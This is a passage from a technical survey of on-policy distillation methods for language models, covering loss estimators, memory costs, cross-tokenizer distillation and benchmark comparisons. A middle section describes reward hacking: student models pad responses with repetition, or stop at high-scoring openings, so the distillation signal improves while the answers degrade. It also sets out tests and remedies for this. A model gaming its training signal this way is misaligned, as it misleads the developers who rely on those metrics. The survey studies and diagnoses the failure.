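Averaged over many draws, the sampled-token update equals the full-vocabulary one. But more than half of the average push on "Canberra" comes from the one draw in ten that picks it, so the student needs many samples to learn what it could learn from the full distribution at once. Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. Song and Zheng describe vOPD, which subtracts the average score at the prefix, −1.27 in this example. The score for "Sydney" becomes −0.52, and the mistaken push on "Melbourne" shrinks from 0.45 to 0.13.

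A top-k loss has no noise from the choice of token. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the truncation almost lossless because the teacher's probability outside the list is tiny, but the student's probability there can be large. In the table, "Melbourne" has a quarter of the student's probability and gets no push. *Compatibility Matters* (2026), which uses lists of eight tokens, points out this limitation. Some methods that Song and Zheng review add a correction whenever the student picks a token outside the list, which restores the full-vocabulary update on average.

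Fu and colleagues compared the sampled-token and top-k losses by distilling a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy was 28.2% before training, 36.4% with the sampled-token loss and 41.7% with the top-k loss. Much of this difference came from special tokens, such as end-of-sequence markers, that the teacher and student handle differently. Excluding those tokens from the loss raised the sampled-token result to 40.7% and barely changed the top-k result, which was 41.5%.

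The top-k loss also depended on other settings. On AIME 2024, the student scored 17.7% with the top-k loss and 20.4% with the sampled-token loss. When Fu and colleagues stopped the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, it scored 23.6% with the top-k loss and 21.6% with the sampled-token loss. Training collapsed quickly when they didn't rescale the probabilities over the top-k list, and became unstable when the list was very short.

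With reverse KL, none of these losses does much to raise a token's probability if the student gives it very little. If the student gave "Canberra" 0.1% instead of 10%, with the difference going to "Sydney", the full-vocabulary push on "Canberra" would fall from 0.33 to less than 0.01. Forward KL would give a push of 0.80, because it pushes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's.

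Jia and colleagues use this property in their method, AOPD. It keeps the sampled-token update when the score is positive and otherwise switches to forward KL over the teacher's top tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems for students first fine-tuned on worked solutions for 1,000 or 3,000 steps.

| Student | Before distillation | Sampled token | Forward KL everywhere | AOPD |
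|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 steps | 36.5 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 steps | 45.9 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3,000 steps | 41.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.2 |

The gain over the sampled-token loss is largest for the least prepared student, as expected from the argument about unlikely tokens. A preference-distilled student starts much closer to its teacher, so it should gain less from forward KL. Full-vocabulary reverse KL is the natural default where memory allows, and a top-k loss with rescaling is the next choice where it doesn't.

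### Whether a token answers for later ones

A token affects the text that follows it, so an update can also hold it responsible for later disagreements with the teacher. Let dₜ be log q − log π at token t, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The weight on that token's update is then

dₜ + γ · dₜ₊₁ + γ² · dₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, this gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL divergence over whole responses. The sum leaves out earlier tokens because they are already fixed when the student samples token t. Including them would be like adding a baseline, which doesn't change the average update.

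When the discount factor γ is 0, each token is credited only with its own reward. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that modern implementations use this setting. Thinking Machines Lab chose it for simplicity, after finding that higher discount factors did not improve performance. AlignDistil's loss works the same way, since it takes the response as fixed and leaves out the student's influence on which prefixes occur.

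Noise increases sharply as the discount γ approaches 1. Suppose the values of d along a response are independent and equally variable. The variance of the weight is then 1 / (1 − γ²) times that of a single d, or about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the variance grows with the number of tokens left, so the weight of the first token in a 1,000-token response has 1,000 times the variance of a single d. Each weight also multiplies a noisy gradient, and the products add up over the response, which is why the worst-case bounds derived by Fu and colleagues grow even faster.

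*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* notes that later terms may also be less trustworthy, because the teacher scores them on prefixes that depend more and more on the student's own choices.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab with γ = 0, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was predictable from the text before it. Immediate scores can therefore locate a mistake when the teacher assigns the first wrong word a low probability, but they miss a choice that the teacher rates as likely and that leads to an error later.

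Changing the discount won't make up for a badly matched teacher. In one experiment in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student scored 7.10 before training. After ten updates with a new teacher, it scored 3.07 when later tokens were counted and 3.15 when they were ignored. Each figure comes from a single run.

If later tokens seem to matter, a developer can compute the immediate part of the update exactly over the vocabulary and sample only the later part, as Song and Zheng describe for an earlier method, MiniLLM. But with a flexible student, both kinds of update lead to the same teacher distribution, so γ = 0 is the better starting point.

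Token-by-token distillation also allows training on unfinished responses, because no score depends on the full response. In one method that Song and Zheng review, the student starts with short pieces of text and moves on to longer ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 53 hours instead of 148, and accuracy stayed within half a point. However, very short pieces made a weaker student perform worse on unfamiliar problems, which limits how much time the method can save.

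### Memory and computation

The estimates below compare AlignDistil with PPO when every model has 1.5 billion parameters. A typical training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter it updates (for the weights, gradients and optimiser state) and 2 bytes for each frozen one. One unit of computation is a forward pass over one token, and a training pass counts as three units. The PPO row assumes one training pass over each response.

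| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory (GB) | Computation per response token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 54 | 10 |
| Distillation, fresh responses | Student | Preference-trained, reverse-trained | 30 | 6 |
| Distillation, stored responses | Student | Preference-trained, reverse-trained | 30 | 5 |
| Distillation, stored responses and teacher | Student | None | 24 | 3 |

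Most of the memory saving comes from having no critic to train. The figures leave out activations, logits and the working memory for generating text. The number of units also understates how long it takes to generate new responses, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that the teacher's forward passes are easy to spread across GPUs.

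Including the preparation changes the ranking. A DPO run processes two responses per prompt, each with a reference pass and a training pass, which takes 8 units if all responses have the same length. Training a reward model takes 6. The complete pipeline therefore takes 16 units with PPO and 22 with on-policy AlignDistil, which needs two DPO runs. Distillation with the plain implicit reward needs one DPO run and takes 14 units in total. Both forms of distillation need less compute if the developer already has a DPO model.

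Logits can take up more memory than the models. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so at 2 bytes per logit, each model's logits take up 0.3 MB per prefix and 0.3 GB for a 1,000-token response. The student's logits also need memory for gradients. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses the sampled-token loss because the full-vocabulary comparison does not fit in memory during the backward pass. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a similar reason, citing long responses and several samples per prompt.

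Storing the teacher's outputs in advance makes the problem worse. For 63,000 responses of 500 tokens, full logits would fill almost 10 terabytes. Keeping only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each prefix would take about 3 GB, but the mixing weight could not be changed afterwards, because the stored list contains only the finished mixture.

The developer can also store each frozen model's final internal state and recompute the logits when needed, as Song and Zheng report that DeepSeek-V4 does. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this would take about 97 GB for each of the two models. This method keeps logits for the whole vocabulary available, and the developer can still change the weight later.

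### Teachers with a different tokenizer

AlignDistil's frozen models come from the student's own initial checkpoint, so all three split text into the same tokens. A developer who distils from a larger model of another family can't rely on this. If the teacher splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" and the student splits it into "Canb" and "erra", there is no point inside the word where their next-token probabilities can be compared.

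*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) compares the models over aligned spans, which are stretches of text that begin and end at the same characters under both tokenizers. In the example, the span is the whole word "Canberra". Each model's log-probability for the span is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens in it. If the teacher gives "Can" −0.5 and "berra" −0.1, the span gets −0.6.

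CTPD then trains the student with a modified DPO loss on stored preference pairs. The teacher takes the place of the reference model, so the student's target starts from the teacher instead of the student's own initial checkpoint. A normal and a reverse-trained copy of the teacher also give each span a weight:

w = exp( ± clip( log [ π⁺(span) / π⁻(span) ] ) )

The sign is positive in preferred responses and negative in rejected ones, and the log-ratio is clipped to between −0.5 and 1.5. Weights therefore range from 0.61 to 4.5 for spans in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 for spans in rejected ones.

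The main test used Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. The student's average score on six benchmarks was 63.0 before training, 65.6 with ordinary DPO, 66.2 with token-weighted DPO and 67.4 with CTPD. With a 1-billion-parameter student, CTPD beat token-weighted DPO by 0.7 points. When Nguyen and colleagues used the student instead of the teacher as the reference model, the larger student's average fell to 65.3, below ordinary DPO, so the gain depends on using the teacher as the reference. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, with no judge comparing responses, so the scores are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the student's answers.

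CTPD also scores only spans in the stored responses, so the student never sees how the teacher ranks the alternatives. That ranking is what makes distillation informative at a single prefix. Song and Zheng describe methods that match individual tokens wherever the teacher's and student's vocabularies overlap. In one analysis they cite, adding span scores to this stricter matching made results worse for all three pairs of models tested.

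## How the distillation fails and how to detect it

A falling distillation loss shows that the student's probabilities are getting closer to the teacher's on the text the student writes, but not that the text is good. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to give next-token probabilities after prefixes that it would rarely write itself, and it can give bad continuations higher probability than good ones. The student then learns these probabilities, and its responses get worse even as the loss falls. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking.

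### Scores on unfamiliar prefixes

Luo and colleagues give an example of a teacher encouraging a mistake. The question includes the fact that 3⁴⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. When stating the smallest positive exponent with this property, the student writes 400 instead of 100. The student gives the first digit, 4, a probability of 51.9%, and the teacher gives it 59.7%. The signal for that token is log(0.597 / 0.519), or +0.14, so the update makes the mistake more likely.

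Luo and colleagues then chose 200 points in student solutions and compared two possible next steps at each, one valid and one that contradicted the question. The teacher gave the invalid step a higher average log-probability at 54 points, and 49 of these were among the 60 where the student's own next step was wrong. The teacher was therefore least reliable where the student most needed correction. At those 60 points it did only slightly better than the student, which favoured the invalid step at 56.

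The remedy compares the teacher's probabilities with and without one condition of the question, and gives more weight to the tokens that depend on that condition. This cut the 49 errors to 27, while hiding random text of the same length cut them only to 46. The method works only when the prompt has a condition that can be removed, and many open-ended prompts don't have one.

Long prefixes make the problem worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut long student solutions at several points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points above after 16,000. In training, length limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 collapsed late. In the 15,000-token run, the increase in randomness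 of the student's choices began at the ends of responses and spread towards the beginning.

### A collapse with a normal loss curve

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with one that collapsed. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint the student started from. In the collapsed run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, a finished assistant, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a raw text predictor. Both runs used the sampled-token loss for 100 rounds of 256 responses. The table shows results on 90 competition problems.

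| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Reached length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Its student, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

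The loss levelled off as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one, and accuracy in the collapsed run rose by 5.2 points. A developer who tracked only these two metrics could have taken the run for a modest success, but the failure is obvious from the response lengths.

Cui and colleagues also checked whether the collapsed student had learned the teacher's scores or had just drifted. Among responses from the untrained student, they compared the 10% the teacher scored highest with the 10% it scored lowest. Training shifted the student's log-probabilities in favour of the high-scoring group in both runs, by 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the collapsed run. This fits their account, but the high-scoring group contained much of the repetitive text, so a student that had become repetitive for another reason might show a similar shift.

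### Why repetition can score well

At any prefix, the average signal for the student's own choice of token is −KL( π ‖ q ), which is at most zero. It is clearly negative where the two models disagree, as they often do in ordinary text. Deep inside a repetition, both models are almost certain of the next token, so the average signal is close to its maximum of zero. One of the untrained student's high-scoring responses repeated "T 10" over 2,000 times until it reached the length limit.

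A student can raise the average signal of a wrong solution by adding repeated tokens. If the solution has 200 tokens with an average signal of −0.5, adding 1,800 repeated tokens with an average of −0.001 raises the average for the whole response to about −0.05. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this length exploitation in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They also observed the opposite, in which the student writes an opening phrase that the teacher rates highly and then stops. Both patterns go back to early work such as MiniLLM, where Song and Zheng note that, without safeguards such as length normalisation, reverse KL could fall while the student learned repeated, short or meaningless responses.

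Dilution explains the high average score, but it doesn't fully explain why training makes responses longer. When each token is credited only with its own signal, the token that starts the padding gets no credit for the padding that follows. A more direct cause would be a teacher that gives the next repeated token a higher probability than the student does. If the student gives it 90% and the teacher 99%, the signal is +0.095, and the update strengthens the repetition. Computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, as AlignDistil does, would not prevent this, because the error is in the teacher's probabilities.

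### A test before training

Cui and colleagues found that the problem was visible before the first update. They sampled responses from the untrained student, ranked them by the teacher's average signal and divided them into ten equal groups. With the JustRL teacher, responses in higher-scoring groups were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's own. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer, more repetitive and more likely to reach the length limit. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

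In the Qwen3-4B case, the evidence of the failure comes from length and repetition. Correctness is a weak indicator because the untrained student was right only 0.2% of the time. None of the teacher's own responses were severely repetitive, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues reduce the same idea to one number, the average signal per token on correct responses minus that on incorrect ones. One of their teachers started with a negative value that later became positive, and that teacher produced the best student, so the test is worth repeating during training. It is less clear how much harm a negative value does. They describe another student, whose teacher's value stayed negative, as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but their results table lists 13.5% for the same pair and method.

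The ranking test works for a teacher built from preference models too. If the student is still identical to the reference model, the signal under the original AlignDistil mixture is

log q − log π = λ · log( π_pref / π_ref ) − log Z(prefix)

so the test mostly checks the implicit reward on the student's own responses, including its worst ones. An independent judge can take the place of the correctness check. The sample has to be large enough to include rare failures. If 4% of responses are repetitive, 1,000 responses would contain about 40 of them.

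### Masking and warm-up

Cui and colleagues masked bad responses by setting the loss to zero for any that reached the length limit or otherwise failed, and kept the teacher and training data the same. The masked run began to degrade like the original but then recovered. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about 10% of responses contributed to the loss. Masking added 2.58 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.51 with the 8-billion-parameter one, where accuracy fell on two of the four sets.

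A length limit alone won't catch every bad response. One of the untrained student's responses repeated the same nonsense line more than 2,000 times and then ended by itself, well below the limit, so a filter should also look for repetition. A length limit can also discard good long answers, and a developer should first check that it leaves room for them.

Warm-up changes the student instead. Before distillation, the developer fine-tunes it on complete responses written by the teacher, so that it rarely produces the bad text that the teacher would reward. The warmed-up student never collapsed and reached an average of 16.38%. This is 6.2 points higher than the original run, but some of the lead comes from starting with a better student, so it doesn't measure the effect of preventing collapse alone.

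Wang and colleagues tried limiting the signal d, either by clipping it or by replacing it with sign(d) · log(1 + |d|). With one teacher, average accuracy rose from 28.1% to 28.6% with clipping and 30.4% with the logarithm. With a stronger teacher, it rose from 26.7% to 28.1% with clipping and 26.8% with the logarithm. Clipping also kept responses shorter. Both changes require almost no extra computation, but the logarithm leaves small signals nearly unchanged, including positive ones that can keep a repetition going.

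### More reliable answers, but no newly solvable problems

Even successful distillation may only make the student better at what it could already do. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the student to each of the 90 problems, before and after training with two successful teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR. Training with JustRL-1.5B raised the success rate on 91% of the problems that the untrained student could solve at least once, by an average of 22.6 points. Training with DeepScaleR raised it on 84% of them, by an average of 14.7 points. But the trained students' advantage over the untrained one shrank as the number of attempts per problem grew, and it disappeared at 256 attempts.

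A few problems at first seemed solvable only after training. Cui and colleagues drew another 768 answers to each from the untrained student and checked the solutions by hand, after which no problem remained that only a trained student could solve. In total, the untrained student solved 73 problems and the trained ones solved 65 and 63. Only the untrained student got extra attempts, so these totals don't show that training made the student unable to solve eight or ten problems. Wang and colleagues found the same convergence with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

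These results fit the earlier finding that stored responses work better when the student has to learn something new. Warm-up may help for the same reason.

### The explanation from mismatch

Li and colleagues argue that distillation fails unless the teacher and student reason in similar ways and the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. They measure similarity by the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely next tokens after prefixes written by the student.

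The main comparison used one 1.5-billion-parameter student and two teachers with similar scores. Distillation from JustRL-1.5B closed over 80% of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. Distillation from a 7-billion-parameter model, which was slightly stronger than JustRL, brought no improvement. Overlap rose from about 72% to 91% with JustRL and stayed flat with the larger model. Distilling the stronger 7-billion-parameter model into JustRL erased nearly everything JustRL had gained from reinforcement learning.

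The unsuccessful teacher scored a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL, so both teachers would have passed the ranking test. Li and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful teacher's signals pointed in different directions at different tokens and largely cancelled out, which would explain why the gradients were small, but they haven't tested this.

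Song and Zheng cite a proof that even a better teacher can make a student worse at first. Suppose the student solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B 1% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. The teacher uses A 10% of the time and B 60%, so it succeeds 70% of the time, compared with the student's 51%. Training the student to match the teacher therefore discourages method A more strongly than it discourages mistakes. If the student moves halfway to the teacher in log-probability, its success rate falls to 44%, and it reaches 70% only when it matches the teacher completely. A student that stops early, or can't learn method B, can end up worse than it started.

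When reward hacking occurs, the student changes a great deal and the highest-scoring responses are bad. If the problem is mismatch instead, overlap may stay flat and the student may barely improve even when the ranking is sound.

Both groups studied Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and both found that warm-up helps. This doesn't favour either explanation, because warm-up removes most of the student's repetitive responses and also brings it closer to the teacher. Masking stopped the collapse without changing the initial mismatch, which supports Cui and colleagues' explanation. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the student on its own complete, non-repetitive responses and check that its overlap with the teacher stays about the same. Biased scores would be the likely cause if the collapse then disappeared, and mismatch would be more likely if the student still failed to improve. The two causes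 may also be linked, since a teacher's scores are probably least reliable on text very unlike its own.

### Adding a check on the whole response

Where answers can be checked, the result can decide which of the teacher's signals to use. In the method developed by Lin and colleagues, known as OPDVR, the signal d at each sampled token becomes

max(0, d) if the response is correct

min(0, d) if the response is incorrect

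The teacher can then encourage tokens only in correct responses and discourage tokens only in incorrect ones. This rule discarded 40–50% of tokens throughout training. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 4B student, 4B teacher | 1.7B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.8 | 20.9 |
| Distillation plus a separate GRPO reward | 47.7 | 20.5 |
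| OPDVR | 49.1 | 22.8 |
| OPDVR with the rule reversed | 44.6 | not tested |
| Teacher | 50.4 | 30.9 |

OPDVR's gains over ordinary distillation are 1.3 and 1.9 points. The reversed rule, which keeps exactly the tokens that OPDVR discards, did worse than ordinary distillation on all six benchmarks, so OPDVR's gain doesn't come just from training on fewer tokens.

OPDVR should also make the repetitive collapse less likely, because a response that never reaches an answer counts as incorrect, so none of its tokens can be encouraged. But if the student is almost always wrong, only penalties remain, and a penalty on a sampled token doesn't show which token should replace it. Such a student probably needs a warm-up first.

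Adding a separate reward to the distillation loss has a related weakness. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) points out that a group-relative reward adds nothing to the update when all the responses to a prompt get the same score, which leaves only the distillation loss. The reward therefore can't help a collapsed student recover if it fails every time.

Responses to open-ended prompts can't be checked against a correct answer. Lin and colleagues describe a version of their rule that uses only whether a response scored above its group's average, so a reward model could supply the scores. This version averaged 49.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 48.4% for ordinary distillation, but the response scores it used there came from checked answers. Song and Zheng describe another option, ROPD, which derives a list of criteria for each prompt from the differences between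 teacher and student responses and rewards the student for meeting them.

Any such score will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong score makes the rule keep the wrong tokens. If the damage grew in proportion to the share of wrong scores, the results in the table imply that OPDVR would lose its advantage once about 29% of scores were wrong. AlignDistil's explicit reward model ranked 29% of test pairs wrongly, which suggests that an ordinary reward model might add little. The comparison is rough, because errors on pairs differ from errors against a group average. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as the teacher may also share the teacher's mistakes. Simple checks for repetition, missing endings and excessive length need no reward model and can run on every response.

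### Teachers built from preference models

All of these training experiments used ordinary teachers, either larger models or ones trained by reinforcement learning, and nearly all tested mathematics. Their results on collapse, mismatch, masking, warm-up and outcome checks are only suggestive for teachers built from preference models.

AlignDistil's student starts from the same checkpoint as both frozen models, much like the student in the successful JustRL run, so a large initial mismatch is unlikely. Extrapolation weakens this protection by moving the teacher away from any model that has been trained or tested. Preference data also probably contain few examples of endless repetition, which leaves the implicit reward largely untested on such text. The longer responses at large mixing weights could be an early form of the same failure, but the implicit reward's length bias could also explain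 them. The ranking test takes little enough compute to run before every distillation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses repeat or reach the length limit while the loss falls | The teacher's scores favour bad text | Rank the untrained student's responses by teacher signal and inspect the top and bottom tenths | Mask repetitive and truncated responses, or warm up the student |
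| Responses shrink to an opening phrase | Openings score better than complete answers | Compare the average signal of openings with that of full responses | Clip the signal and mask incomplete answers |
| Quality and token overlap both stay flat | Mismatch between teacher and student | Measure overlap on student prefixes, and check that good responses still score higher | Warm up on teacher responses, or use a teacher closer to the student |
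| Overlap is high but quality doesn't improve, or falls to an earlier level | The teacher has nothing new to teach | Compare the teacher with its own starting checkpoint | Change the teacher |
| Late tokens become random, and the randomness spreads towards the beginning of the response | The teacher is unreliable after long student prefixes | Let the teacher finish student responses cut at several points | Lower the length limit |
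| Responses lengthen steadily as the mixing weight rises | Too much extrapolation, or length bias in the reward | Compare quality with a lower-weight run at similar length | Lower the weight or bound the teacher |
| A separate reward makes no difference | All responses to a prompt get the same score | Count the prompts with mixed scores | Choose prompts that the student sometimes gets right |
| Single answers improve, but many attempts solve no new problems | The student is only reinforcing what it can already do | Compare success over many attempts before and after training | Add stored responses that contain the missing skill |

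## Speed and final quality compared with response-level training

Researchers claim that token-level training needs fewer updates, uses less compute, and produces a better final model. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Halving the number of updates saves no compute if each update takes twice as much, and a policy that improves quickly at first may level off early.

### AlignDistil's benchmark results

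Zhang and colleagues compared AlignDistil with DPO, PPO and Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that uses the implicit reward of each token. They used each method to train the same two 1.5-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the responses. Its judgments matched human preferences 67.6% of the time in a standard test of judges, compared with 69.2% for the best GPT-4 judge they list and 65.7% for individual people.

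The AlignDistil row in the table shows the version with fresh responses. The AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard columns give win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval 2.0 corrected for length and Arena-Hard for style.

| Method | Qwen2: AlpacaEval | Qwen2: MT-Bench | Qwen2: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5: MT-Bench | Qwen2.5: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1 | 5.63 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 6.60 | 12.7 |
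| DPO, coefficient 0.1 | 6.4 | 5.89 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 6.98 | 14.8 |
| DPO, coefficient 0.01 | 10.7 | 6.38 | 6.8 | 14.1 | 6.95 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.9 | 6.13 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 7.21 | 13.7 |
| RTO | 8.9 | 6.26 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 6.94 | 16.6 |
| AlignDistil | 12.9 | 6.45 | 6.7 | 19.5 | 7.31 | 23.0 |

AlignDistil has the best score in five of the six columns, but it leads every other method by a wide margin only on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5. On Qwen2, DPO with a smaller coefficient comes close on all three benchmarks and needs no teacher or second round of training.

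The PPO runs look weak. On Qwen2, PPO did worse than ordinary DPO on two of the three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues mostly used their training software's default settings, and they scored Qwen2's responses with a reward model built on Qwen2.5 because one built on Qwen2 made PPO unstable. On Qwen2.5, PPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval score is within the margin of error of AlignDistil's. Without the correction, AlignDistil leads by 22.1% to 12.7%, probably mostly because its answers are longer.

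The RTO runs also used an early version of the method, which tended to produce overly long responses, so Zhang and colleagues used a KL coefficient five times PPO's to keep it stable. RTO's developers have since revised the method to fix this problem.

AlignDistil's lead over PPO is clearer on summaries of Reddit posts. In 1,000 comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, DPO won 85.7%, PPO 87.7%, RTO 90.8% and AlignDistil about 92.5%. AlignDistil also scored higher than PPO on the reward model used to train PPO, averaging 2.46 against 2.22, so PPO had not achieved as high a reward as it could have. Its KL penalty may have held it back, or it may have needed more updates or better settings.

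### Moving the same rewards to the end

AlignDistil and PPO differ in their reward, their loss and their use of the teacher's full distribution, so the benchmark scores don't show whether token-level rewards made the difference. A better test is to keep the rewards the same and change only when they arrive. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, ran this test with the revised version of RTO. It gives PPO the following reward at each token:

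β₁ · log [ π_pref / π_ref ] − β₂ · log [ π / π_ref ]

The first term is the implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from a small reward model, which discourages extremely long or short responses.

They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. All the runs in the table use PPO, and the win rates (in percent) are again corrected for length and style.

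| Rewards given to PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary reward model, at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO rewards, at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO rewards, moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO rewards, all moved to the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO rewards, with the implicit rewards subtracted again at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, each response gets the same total reward, but the results get worse the later the rewards arrive. Delaying them to the end of the response lowers the score by about 6 points on AlpacaEval and 7 on Arena-Hard. This is strong evidence that token-level rewards can produce a better final model, even when the response-level version has a critic.

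The last row helps explain why. Subtracting all the implicit rewards at the final token makes the total reward equal to the reward model's score. Ignoring KL penalties, the return from any token is then that score minus the implicit rewards of the tokens before it, which therefore act as a baseline. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward helps mainly as a baseline, rather than as a better measure of quality. A perfect critic would already provide such a baseline, so the gain also suggests that PPO's critic was far from perfect.

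SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, scored 25.5% on AlpacaEval without token-level rewards or reinforcement learning. This is within the margin of error of RTO's score. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored only 14.5%.

### Small students with larger teachers

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* compares end-of-response and token-by-token rewards for small students that learn from a larger teacher. The researchers trained the teacher with DPO and used its implicit reward to train students with PPO. GPT-4 then compared each student's responses with those of a student trained by the researchers' own method, ADPA. The student that received the whole reward at the end won 27.7% of these comparisons, and the student that received it token by token won 40.0%. These win rates are not corrected for response length, but token-level rewards also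 did better in the RTO experiment.

ADPA goes further and uses the implicit reward of every candidate token. At each prefix of responses the student wrote before training, it maximises

Σ π(token | prefix) · log [ π_pref(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ]

while also fine-tuning the student on the preferred responses. The sum contains no KL penalty, so on its own it corresponds to a mixing weight λ of infinity: the best student would always pick the token with the largest log-ratio. A token that rose from 0.01% to 0.1% would beat one that rose from 50% to 60%. The fine-tuning counteracts this, as does the restriction to tokens among the teacher's 50 most likely.

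The full distribution may not be the only reason ADPA outperforms the token-level PPO student, because ADPA also has no critic, trains on stored responses and replaces the KL penalty with fine-tuning.

ADPA was also tested with a preference-trained teacher and a larger student than AlignDistil's, with LLaMA-2-13B teaching LLaMA-2-7B. The results depend on the benchmark. In direct comparisons, the DPO-trained student won 28.7% of the time against ADPA after training on one preference dataset and 38.6% after training on another. On MT-Bench, ADPA scored 4.53 with the first dataset, above DPO's 4.29 but below the 4.70 from ordinary fine-tuning. With the second, it scored 4.40, below DPO's 4.51.

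A two-stage version did better, scoring 5.08 and 4.86 on MT-Bench. It first trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on both preferred and rejected responses, then applies ADPA. On the first dataset, the matching stage alone reached 4.96, so most of the gain there came from matching the teacher directly.

The log-ratio also mattered much less for the largest student. When the researchers removed the reference model and used only the teacher's probabilities, the 7-billion-parameter student still won 46.2% of comparisons with full ADPA, while a 500-million-parameter student won only 31.6%. All of these students learned from a larger model, so the experiments don't show how AlignDistil, whose teacher and student are the same size, would work at 7 billion parameters.

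### AlignDistil's convergence test

The evidence so far concerns the final model. To measure speed, Zhang and colleagues trained three versions on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, all with the contrastive reward and a KL coefficient of 0.08, which corresponds to a constant weight w of 1.25. They differ in what the policy learns from each response:

- The response-level version multiplies every token's update by the total reward.
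- The token-level version multiplies each token's update by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards.
- AlignDistil compares the student with the full teacher distribution at each prefix and ignores later tokens.

The response-level version improved most slowly. AlignDistil progressed more than twice as fast as the token-level version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to averaging exactly over all possible next tokens instead of relying on the sampled one.

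This test measures progress by the average contrastive reward per token, the same reward all three versions were trained on. A policy that quickly learned to exploit errors in that reward would therefore also look fast. An independent judge could have checked whether the responses improved as quickly as the reward did.

The response-level version also had neither a critic nor a baseline estimated from its rewards, so its updates were probably noisier than necessary. Subtracting the average score of a few other responses to the same prompt would have been an easy improvement. The test therefore shows that AlignDistil beats a version of response-level training that few developers would use.

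The printed formula for the response-level version also contains a mistake. Its KL term has the same effect as subtracting 0.08 from every reward, so it doesn't keep the policy close to the preference-trained model. If the code matches the formula, the response-level version was trained on a different objective from the other two.

Even in the comparison between AlignDistil and the token-level version, the methods differ both in whether they use the full distribution and in whether they credit later rewards. Testing a token-level version that ignores later rewards would separate the two effects.

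### Speed against a stronger rival

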